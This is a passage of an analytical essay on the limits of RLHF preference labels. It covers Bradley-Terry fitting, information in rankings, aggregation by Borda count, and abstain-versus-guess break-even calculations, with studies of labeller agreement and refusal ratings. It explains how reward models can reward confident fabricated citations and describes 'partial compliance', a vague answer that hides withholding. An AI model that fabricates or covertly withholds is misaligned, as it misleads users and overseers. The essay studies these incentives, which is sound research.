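Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a language model. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, the second beat the third at a rate that varied between datasets, and no example compared the first with the third. The model's learned preferences swung from near 0% to near 100% after fairly small changes in the data. Some swings occurred where the theory did not predict them, which the researchers tentatively attributed to existing biases in the model and difficulties in training.

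They also prove that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry for rankings of three or more, and suggest that longer rankings would make preference models more robust. But the theorem compares the probability of a whole ranking with the probability of a pair. A ranking's probability is a product of several numbers below one, so it can change less. Within a ranking, the predicted probability for any pair still follows the Bradley-Terry formula and is just as sensitive. Rankings help here instead because a labeller who ranks A, B and C has to compare A with B.

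### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so a binary preference label carries at most one bit. Four completions can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Nine completions can be ordered in 362,880 ways, which raises the maximum to about 18.5 bits. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but together they carry at most about half the information that 36 independent yes-or-no answers could.

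These maximums apply only if every order was equally likely beforehand. In the example of the obscure researcher, the reward model already gave the labeller's ranking a 29% chance, so the ranking adds only 1.8 bits.

Even if all 33,207 of InstructGPT's training prompts had come with an exact ranking of nine completions, the rankings would have held at most 77 kilobytes of information, about as much as a small photograph. The network being trained had 6 billion parameters.

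Labellers' mistakes reduce the figure further. Suppose that two labellers agree on 72.6% of pairs, close to the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues found among their researchers. Suppose also that every pair has one right answer, and that each labeller finds it with the same probability p and errs independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, which gives p ≈ 0.84

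If each completion in a pair is equally likely to be the right choice, one such label gives about 0.36 bits of information about which one is right. A majority vote of three labellers would be right about 93% of the time.

These results depend on the assumptions. If both labellers use the same shortcut, such as always picking the longer completion, the calculation gives a full bit of information about quality per label, even though neither labeller judged quality. Labellers who never make a mistake could also produce the 72.6% agreement if 84% of them preferred one completion and 16% preferred the other, so the agreement rate cannot separate error from a difference in taste.

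### What more labels cannot settle

Even unlimited, perfect labels would leave four things undetermined. One is the overall level of the scores for a given prompt. Adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the gaps between them, and the constant cancels out of the Plackett-Luce formula because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare completions of the same prompt. OpenAI shifted its scores so that demonstrations averaged zero, which fixed the average across all prompts but didn't change the differences between prompts.

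Ranking the completions to a prompt does not determine the overall level of their scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. This does not matter when a policy only has to find the best completion to a single prompt, but it does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. A trained network will still output some level for each prompt, but that level comes from its starting weights and from what it has generalised. The method of Hejna and colleagues avoids this problem because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, which rules out adding a constant. This determines the level, but does not show whether any of the completions were good.

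Rankings alone cannot establish an absolute line between acceptable and unacceptable completions. Adding the same constant to every fitted score for a prompt doesn't change the probability of the labels, but a large enough constant puts every completion above any given threshold, and subtracting a large enough one puts every completion below it. If four completions all recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, the labeller still has to put one of them first, and the resulting ranking looks like a ranking of four excellent answers. The yes-or-no answers that OpenAI did not use to train its reward model could have distinguished these cases.

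A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model that matched all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Three consistent labellers are enough to create such a cycle. If they rank the completions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each majority is two to one, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three completions the same score. Xu and Kankanhalli note that their own results do not apply to preferences of this kind. Asking each labeller for a ranking also hides any cycle in that person's own judgement, which separate questions about pairs might have revealed.

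The fourth thing a label leaves out is preference strength. Suppose 60% of labellers find A better than B by one unit of benefit, and 40% find B better by one unit. A is then ahead by 0.2 units on average. If the 40% find B better by ten units instead, B is ahead by an average of 3.4 units. The labels are the same in both cases, so no method can tell the cases apart from the labels alone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of completions by average benefit.

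Under some conditions, the rate of disagreement can reveal how strong a preference is, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference between two completions is large. The Bradley-Terry model is based on this idea. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training on pairs recovers the correct order by average benefit if each completion's value varies between judgements by random amounts that follow the same distribution for every completion. This condition fails when a completion is vital to a few people and a mild annoyance to everyone else. The disagreement then comes from a real difference in needs, and its frequency doesn't measure how much is at stake for either group.

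### Mixed groups and average wins

A reward model gives each completion a single score, even when its labellers want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they were following. They prove that training on pairs combines such judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any completion any score.

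Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and five labellers compare three correct answers. One is short, one is a full explanation, and one is the same explanation after a rambling introduction. Three labellers want brevity and rank the answers short, full, rambling, from best to worst. The other two want the explanation and rank them full, rambling, short.

| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against full | Wins against rambling | Average | Fitted score |
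|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.31 |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −0.93 |

Most labellers prefer the short answer to each of the others, but the full explanation gets the highest score because everyone ranks it above the rambling one. The reward model predicts that 58% of people will prefer the full explanation to the short answer, although 60% of its labellers chose the short answer. Fitting the whole rankings with Plackett-Luce also puts the full explanation first, and raises the predicted figure to 62%.

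The result depends on which other completions the labellers saw. Without the rambling answer, the short one would win by three votes to two. In RLHF, labellers rank whatever completions the models write, so a batch with many clumsy variants of one answer can raise the score of that answer's best version.

Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the three who want brevity pretend to prefer the rambling answer to the full explanation, the full explanation's average falls to 40% and the short answer comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known this weakness of the Borda count and that it gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences.

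In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority then has slightly less to read, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford to study.

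Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option's value normally equalled its number, but from 0.8 upwards it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. These options still had the highest average value. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which places these options near the middle because half the time they are worth zero and lose almost every comparison. The Borda count generally gives less weight to extreme values. This hurts the students who need the grant, but the researchers add that favouring whichever group has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

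The theorems show that these losses can occur, but not how large they are in real data. With the two kinds of labeller in the egg example, the reward model scores the short answer higher once more than two-thirds of labellers want it, and contradicts the majority only when that share is between a half and two-thirds. Whether a real dataset has many prompts in that range depends on who the labellers were, how much they disagreed and which completions they saw, which can be determined only by measuring people.

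## Why one label cannot price a refusal against a fabrication

Even when labellers all want the same thing, their labels can leave out information a reward model needs. Suppose a prompt asks for the title and year of an obscure researcher's first paper. A policy that does not know the answer can abstain or guess. Whether the guess is worth making depends on its chance of being right and on the harm a false citation would do. Winner-loser labels do not record that harm, and the reward gap used in its place does not measure it.

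### Different reasons, same record

Suppose three labellers each compare an abstention with a citation and pick the abstention. The first searched for the cited paper and found that it does not exist. The second thought the request looked like an attempt to dig into a private person's past, and the third liked the abstention's modest tone. All three choices produce the same label, although the developers would want the reward model to mark down fabrications in the first case, to favour refusals of intrusive requests in the second, and to learn very little in the third.

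The table pairs each of three kinds of prompt with each of three kinds of completion. A black dot marks completions that should rank below a refusal. A white dot marks completions that would probably rank above a refusal if the labeller checked nothing.

| Prompt | Refuse | Comply truthfully | Comply with made-up content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: the year of the first Moon landing | Needlessly unhelpful | Correct year ○ | Wrong year ● ○ |
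| Unanswerable for this policy: the obscure paper | Abstention | Possible only by a lucky guess ○ | False citation ● ○ |
| Harmful: how to track an ex-partner's phone in secret | Harm refusal | Method that works ● | Method that does not work ● |

When a refusal beats any of the four completions with a black dot, the label records only that the refusal won. The same label therefore covers a caught error, a caught fabrication and two kinds of harm. When a refusal loses to a completion with a white dot, the label doesn't show whether the winner was a correct answer or a false one that nobody checked.

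Tone matters because a reward model can learn it more easily than whether a paper exists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with preference models, the networks that predict human choices, on pairs of completions built to isolate features such as length and style. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of the evaluations.

### When both completions are bad

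Often both completions are bad. A policy with no information about the researcher may write two false citations, one dated 2009 and one dated 2011. If the labeller has to choose, they may pick the one with the more convincing journal name. For the phone-tracking prompt, one labeller may choose the method that doesn't work, because it does less damage, while another chooses the method that works, because it does what the user asked.

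Allowing ties does not help much. OpenAI dropped tied pairs, so two equally bad citations would have given InstructGPT's reward model no training signal. A labeller could prefer an abstention in the same set, but only if the policy had written one. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model may never produce an "I don't know", which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to encourage. He suggests first using demonstrations to teach the model to abstain in some cases, but worries that it might then abstain too much.

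### The break-even point

We can set the reward for abstaining to 0 because only differences between rewards matter. The shares in this calculation are assumptions chosen to illustrate the incentive.

If labellers prefer a correct citation to the abstention 95% of the time, the correct citation's reward is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 higher than the abstention's, because the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is the logarithm of the odds.

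If labellers usually miss the fabrication and prefer a false citation to the abstention 70% of the time, the false citation's reward is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the abstention's. Correct and false citations then both earn more than the abstention, so guessing has a higher expected reward even when the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

If labellers prefer the false citation only 20% of the time, its reward is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. For a policy whose guess is right with probability p:

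expected reward of guessing = p × 2.94 − (1 − p) × 1.39

This is positive when p exceeds 1.39 / (2.94 + 1.39), or 32%. The policy should abstain below that level of confidence and guess above it. The next table holds the share for correct citations at 95% and varies the other share.

| Share of comparisons in which labellers prefer the false citation | Its reward | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above |
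|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.85 | 0% (it always pays) |
| 20% | −1.39 | 32% |
| 5% | −2.94 | 50% |
| 1% | −4.60 | 61% |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 70% |

At the bottom of the table, each tenfold improvement in catching fabrications raises the break-even by about ten points. A break-even of 90% needs a penalty of 26.5, nine times the reward for a correct citation. To produce a penalty that large, labellers would have to prefer the false citation in only about one comparison in 323 billion.

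The break-even can also move for reasons unrelated to false citations. Suppose labellers still prefer the false citation 20% of the time, but prefer the correct one only 60% of the time, perhaps because they cannot confirm that it is correct. The reward for being right falls to 0.41 and the break-even rises from 32% to 77%. The policy becomes much more cautious, even though errors are no more harmful and labellers catch no more of them.

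This assumes that the policy can estimate its own chance of being right and that it maximises expected reward. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the change gradual, but training still favours the option with the higher expected reward.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model can distinguish a correct citation from a false one. If it cannot, both get the same score. Suppose half the citations in the training comparisons were correct. With the 95% and 20% shares, a citation beats an abstention in 57.5% of comparisons, so every citation gets a reward of about +0.30. There is no break-even, and the policy does best by always guessing. If fewer than 40% of the citations had been correct, it would do best by always abstaining, even when it could have given a correct citation.

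A developer who can check answers and set a penalty for errors can directly choose how likely an answer must be to be correct before answering is better than abstaining. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above λ/(1+λ). With a penalty of 9, that threshold is 90%. Checking answers is not enough without a penalty for errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reviews benchmarks that give abstentions no credit and finds that an attempt always has at least as high an expected score as declining.

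### Agreement in place of cost

The break-even point depends on how often labellers prefer a correct answer to an abstention, and how often they prefer an abstention to a fabrication. The harm from a false citation affects the break-even point only if it changes those rates.

A novelist who wants a footnote for a fictional professor may be happy with a citation that has a one-in-three chance of being correct, while a lawyer who plans to cite the paper in court may want at least a 90% chance. Yet both may rank a correct citation first, an abstention second and a false citation last, in which case they would give the completions identical labels.

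*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contains the closest published version of this argument. In its example, removing an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice each win nearly every comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same importance. Most datasets record only one choice between any two completions, so the reward model has to estimate how often one would be preferred from similar pairs.

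Their central theorem is that no training algorithm using only such choices can always pick the best model available. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 abstains on the obscure paper but hedges about the Moon landing, while model 2 invents a citation but answers the Moon question directly. The lawyer and the novelist agree about which completion is better on each prompt, so they supply the same labels. But the lawyer wants model 1 because the citation matters more to them, while the novelist cares more about direct answers and wants model 2. An algorithm that receives identical data must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the model they didn't want.

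This is a worst-case result. The labels are enough when one model is better on every prompt, but training does seem to make a model better on some prompts and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases may be noise, since the loss on one label is an imperfect measure of quality.

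*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies the point to populations with different stakes, but Whitfill and Slocum's version applies even to a single developer's preferences.

Labellers also often cannot judge how much harm a refusal or a fabrication would do. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labellers could not see the context in which people would read a completion. Earlier in the project, OpenAI asked labellers whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labellers had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. A labeller who sees only the request for a title and year cannot know whether it came from the novelist or the lawyer.

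Choices between options that involve risk can show how much worse a person considers one outcome than another. Suppose the lawyer compares ten abstentions with ten citations, knowing that one citation is false but not which one. Varying the number of false citations until the lawyer has no preference would reveal the lawyer's break-even point. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as future work, and in their own method they ask labellers how much they would pay for the better completion. In the usual labelling task, labellers compare two texts and have no risk to weigh.

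### What the prompt adds

A reward model receives the prompt as well as the completion, so it can score refusals differently for different prompts. With enough labels, it can learn that refusals usually win on requests to track someone's phone and lose on questions about the Moon landing. This lets it distinguish the rows of the table of prompts and completions, and resolves most of the confusion between harm refusals and abstentions. It works less well for prompts that are rare in the training data, as InstructGPT's answer about eating socks showed.

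Whether a policy should abstain about the obscure paper depends on what the policy has learned, which can't be determined from the prompt. One policy may have learned the researcher's publication list, while another given the same prompt may never have encountered the name. A reward model that could recognise the correct title would score both policies' answers properly. A reward model that cannot recognise it can only use the average result for similar prompts, which trains a habit of citing or abstaining on questions of that type.

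Labelling instructions can make those averages less reliable. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked. This avoids bad labels, but it probably also removes many prompts about obscure subjects. The reward model then scores replies to such prompts using what it learned from questions labellers could answer, where a specific, confident reply was more often correct.

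### Rankings with all three completions

If the labeller ranks a correct citation, an abstention and a false citation together, the abstention falls between the other two. This improves on a dataset that contains only pairs of citations. It can be enough when the policy has almost no chance of being right, since any penalty for a false citation then makes guessing worse than abstaining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) argues that a reward which puts uncertain answers above incorrect ones makes the model default to uncertain answers on unfamiliar questions.

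For a policy that is right some of the time, the order does not determine what to do. These three sets of rewards all produce the same ranking:

| Correct citation | Abstention | False citation | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Goldberg proposes very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstentions and strongly negative scores for wrong answers, and warns that this is not easy to get right. A ranking gives this order but not the size of the gaps between scores. In a fitted reward model, those gaps come from how consistently labellers choose one answer over another.

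Adding a hedged citation to the ranking would give the policy another option. It could offer its best guess, state how sure it is and let the lawyer decide whether 60% is good enough. But a labeller needs many answers, not one comparison, to check whether "60% sure" is accurate. The wording also matters. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as plain fact, its users cannot tell that it is only 70% sure.

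### Unanimous labels

The calculations so far used the rates at which labellers disagree. If every labeller prefers the abstention to the false citation, the labels don't limit the gap between the two, so such labels might seem able to produce the gap of 26.5 that a 90% break-even requires.

In practice, the gap stops growing because developers may penalise large scores or weights, or stop after one pass through the data, as OpenAI did. Suppose, for example, that training minimises the total loss on n unanimous labels for one pair plus half the square of the gap. With 100 labels the gap reaches 3.4, and with 10,000 it reaches 7.2. A gap of 26.5 would take more than eight trillion labels.

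A weaker penalty would widen the gap for every unanimous pair, so a hundred unanimous labels against a spelling mistake would still have the same effect as a hundred against an invented dose of medicine. A developer can widen the gap for the medical labels in this example by counting them several times, but must know how much worse the invented dose is to choose the weight.

### Labellers with better tools

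Labellers who have more time and a search engine will catch more false citations. Suppose those who spot the fabrication always choose the abstention, and the rest choose the fabrication 95% of the time, as they would a correct citation. The fabrication's 70% share in the first calculation then means labellers catch 26% of fabrications, and the 20% share means they catch 79%. They have to catch about 47% before abstaining gets a higher reward than an answer that is certain to be fabricated. Careful checking can therefore reverse the incentive, which none of the other remedies can do if labellers are regularly fooled.

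Researchers are looking for ways to help labellers judge what they cannot easily check. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes having a language model write critiques of a summary and testing whether the critiques help people evaluate it. It also discusses the alternative of giving labellers a chat assistant. Another FAR.AI talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, addresses how people can supervise a model's truthfulness in subjects they do not fully understand.

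These tools improve the labels, but the labels still don't record how much harm an error does. Labellers who catch 99% of fabrications still produce a break-even of only 61%, and it may fall if the tools also make them more certain about correct citations. When labellers prefer correct citations to abstentions 99% of the time and false citations to abstentions 1% of the time, the two gaps are equal and the break-even is 50%. It is still 50% when those rates are 99.9% and 0.1%. Labellers who are equally reliable in both comparisons always produce a policy that guesses when it is more likely right than wrong, whether it is writing for the novelist or the lawyer.

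### Schulman's statement of the problem

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of InstructGPT's researchers, described much of this problem in a 2023 talk called *RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT*. According to The Decoder, he began with demonstrations. A labeller who demonstrates the answer to a question about a *Star Wars* film cannot tell what the network will learn from it. If the network already contains the fact, it learns to answer correctly, but if it doesn't, it learns to answer without having the fact.

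Schulman saw reinforcement learning as a way to teach a model when to answer and when to express uncertainty, since the reward responds to what the model itself wrote. But OpenAI's reward model, he noted, predicted which of two answers people would prefer and gave no effective signal about how much better or more correct that answer was. The model needs that signal to learn when to answer, because the break-even point between answering and expressing uncertainty is a ratio of two such differences. He also noted that labellers may lack the information to verify a claim, and that RLHF relied on approval of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

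Schulman made a broader point in the abstract of another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023). RLHF relies on several approximations in a row, and every one of them can take the outcome further from what its developers intended. In the obscure paper example, the labeller's view of an error approximates the user's, their choice of completion approximates that view, and the fitted score approximates many such choices.

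Goldberg's essay restates the argument for reinforcement learning. One reader objected that InstructGPT hallucinated more than the supervised model, and another replied that this was true only at the largest model size. The first reader's objection is a good one against any claim that RLHF reliably reduces fabrication. It bears less on Schulman's account of knowledge, because OpenAI measured hallucination on tasks where the prompt supplied the facts.

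Later versions of the argument blame labellers' tastes more. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit a preference for confident, fluent answers and so encourage detailed fabrications. DeVilling's further claim that truth has no effect on the reward is too strong. Labellers catch some fabrications and score them lower, and InstructGPT became more accurate on TruthfulQA after training with a reward model.

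DeVilling's examples come from unnamed commercial models. One gave the time in Tokyo to the minute, then said when challenged that it had no access to a clock. Another wrote code for a library called FastJSON, which does not exist, and added that it was much faster than Python's standard module. The user had described the library as hypothetical, so a labeller could reasonably prefer the code to a refusal. That preference would also reward the invented claim about the library's speed.

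## What studies of labellers and users find

The break-even calculations rely on assumed shares for labellers' choices. Researchers have measured how often real labellers agree with each other, how stable their choices are and which errors they miss. A few have looked at how people react to refusals. Their figures cannot simply replace the assumed shares, but they give some idea of which shares are realistic.

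### How often labellers agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed 73% of the time, close to the rate for InstructGPT's training labellers.

The second group agreed more often even though, unlike the training labellers, it had not taken OpenAI's screening test for spotting harmful text and for sensitivity to different groups' preferences. The two groups probably judged different material, so the higher rate need not mean better labels. The second group compared finished models, whose completions may differ more obviously than several attempts by the same model. People who notice fewer subtle problems may also disagree less.

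An agreement rate depends on the pairs and the scoring rules as well as on the labellers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) report 62.7% agreement among labellers who could also call a pair equal. The researchers compared one labeller's answer with the majority answer of three others, and gave half a point when one side chose "equal" and the other picked a winner. Random answers would score about 56% under these rules, so 62.7% is weak agreement.

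Nor does a high rate show that the labels are right, since labellers who all fall for the same false citation agree completely.

### Ratings that contradict comparisons

Bansal and colleagues tested whether preferences depend on how the question is asked. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, wrote five completions to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo rated single completions from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two, with "equal" allowed. The researchers then inferred a preference from each pair of ratings and checked whether it matched the direct comparison.

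| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and direct comparisons disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, for both kinds of judge. Most of these mismatches involve a tie, partly because the rating scale is coarse. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated a large share of the completions 5 or 6, so many pairs tied on ratings even when it could pick a winner in a direct comparison.

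Ties explain only part of the disagreement. Where the ratings and the comparisons each produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the ratings had been unrelated to the comparisons, with the same share of ties, the verdicts would still have matched 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The actual match rates were only a few points higher.

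These pairs were difficult to judge because both completions came from the same model, and labellers contradicted themselves mostly on pairs that judges found close in quality. They would presumably do so less if one completion were correct and the other off-topic. In one published example, comparing and rating drew attention to different qualities. The people comparing two completions liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

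Whether people rated or compared completions also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca completions, and people judged the picks against completions from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared completions directly, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2% and the comparison-trained one to 45.1%. When people rated completions instead, the ratings-trained model gained 5 points and the comparison-trained one 4.3.

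With only 553 instructions, the reversal in that last pair of figures is far too small to be meaningful. It matters more that the comparison-trained model lost its lead. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may partly be measuring how well the reward model learned the habits that comparing brings out.

### Why labellers disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of completions. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators were divided on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, meaning that they disagreed about which completion was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each completion was rated significantly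 better by at least one annotator.

They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
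| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One completion complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both completions refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Pairs in which one completion refuses and the other complies make up only 4% or 5% of a sample, which is a handful of cases, since the team read only 100 to 150 pairs per dataset. In one, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the American government. One completion declines, and the other calls the question fascinating and discusses it. The capabilities category is closest to abstention. In its example, one completion says the garbled sum "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" is impossible to evaluate, and the other offers an interpretation. In MultiPref, annotators were much more often divided over two refusals, where they had to choose between ways of declining. HelpSteer2's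 sample had no such cases, so these shares depend heavily on which prompts a dataset contains.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes. This is convincing for length and format, but less so for fabrication, because their sample contains only pairs that annotators disagreed on. When every annotator misses a fabrication, they agree, and the pair is excluded from the sample.

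In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split among annotators gives a reward gap of zero, so a small gap should mark the pairs that people would disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs held out from training, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49 and 0.40. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help.

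For a new pair, the reward model must predict from the text alone whether people will disagree. The models in this experiment evidently had not learned to do this. As a result, when people disagree about whether a request should be refused, a policy can receive as clear a reward for one choice as it would for an answer that everyone prefers.

The researchers also used ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences to train reward models that predict a range of scores for each completion instead of one number. Detection rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but still not reliable. The models were no less accurate at picking the preferred completion.

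Language models that act as judges were more one-sided. On safety prompts where annotators were split between a refusal and a complying answer, the judging model chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers were refusals, it tended to favour the one that suggested a solution or professional help, and a plain statement of inability lost 71% of the time. WildBench is a benchmark scored by a language model, and Zhang and colleagues read the 50 WildBench prompts that their own model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the choice was between refusing and complying, and the judge preferred complying every time. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify the request, and that reply lost five times. Asking a tenant for a missing lease is a similar request, but six cases are too few to predict how a judge would rate it.

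### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many factual errors people miss. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Some models had hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, and others to sound authoritative. Crowdworkers marked each text for factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

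| Style | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive texts had the fewest errors, but these texts actually had the most. If every error they marked was real, crowdworkers found about 57% of the faulty texts in the cautious style, 21% of those in the ordinary style and 9% of those in the assertive style.

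In the earlier calculation, labellers had to catch about 47% of fabrications before abstaining scored better than making something up. These crowdworkers would have reached that rate only with cautious text, and a false citation with a title, a journal and a year is usually written in the assertive style. They had also been told to look for factual errors and to use Google or Wikipedia, so labellers who only choose a favourite may well catch fewer.

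The researchers rated only about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to a few texts, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The difference between their figures and the crowdworkers' is much larger, at least for the ordinary and assertive styles. The cautious style raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the table leaves those refusals out. The remaining cautious texts were often shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

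In a related experiment with 900 texts, one group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error and another group gave each text an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. The experiment measured the imbalance that encourages guessing, but the result has two limits. The models could attempt all of these tasks, so a refusal deserved a low score. The people giving overall scores may also have cared about factual errors but failed to notice them.

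A labeller's overall impression of a text can also affect their judgement of its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although a statement's truth does not depend on the prompt. So labellers who are asked to rate accuracy separately may not judge it independently of a text's other qualities.

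Scores for assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68). Good texts may sound more assured, so the correlation does not prove that people reward confidence for its own sake.

### How people rate different refusals

Users respond differently to different forms of refusal. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings of replies to 20 questions. Each question looked harmless, and participants were asked to adopt either a benign or a malicious motive for asking it. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence.

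OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question. One answered it fully, and the others refused directly, refused with an explanation, declined but offered related information (redirection), or gave what the researchers call partial compliance, a deliberately vague answer with no statement that anything was withheld. Each participant saw every kind of refusal once, each on a different kind of topic, so that no kind of refusal was tied to one subject. Half the participants saw full answers to the benign requests and refusals of the malicious ones, and the other half saw the reverse.

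These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse, and conclude that the user's motive hardly affects how people judge a reply.

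The study's regression results suggest that motive matters more than its average effect implies. Adding up the coefficients shows that participants with a malicious motive rated direct refusals about 1.1 points more appropriate than participants with a benign motive did, and full answers about 0.3 points less appropriate. These effects largely cancel out when averaged over all replies. Even so, participants playing a malicious role were much more satisfied with a full answer than with any refusal.

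The transparency ratings are a reason to be careful with the recommendation. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, even though a vague answer hides that the model is withholding something. They could not mark down a refusal they had not recognised. Like hallucinated compliance, partial compliance appears to do what the user asked when it does not, though it need not contain anything false.

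Some of the dislike of refusals also comes from the questions, which included how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Almost anyone would be annoyed by a refusal to answer those. The participants were playing roles in single exchanges, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took the roles. The study covers only refusals made to avoid harm, and a user who wants a citation may react differently to a model that says it does not know one.

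### Where reward models and users differ

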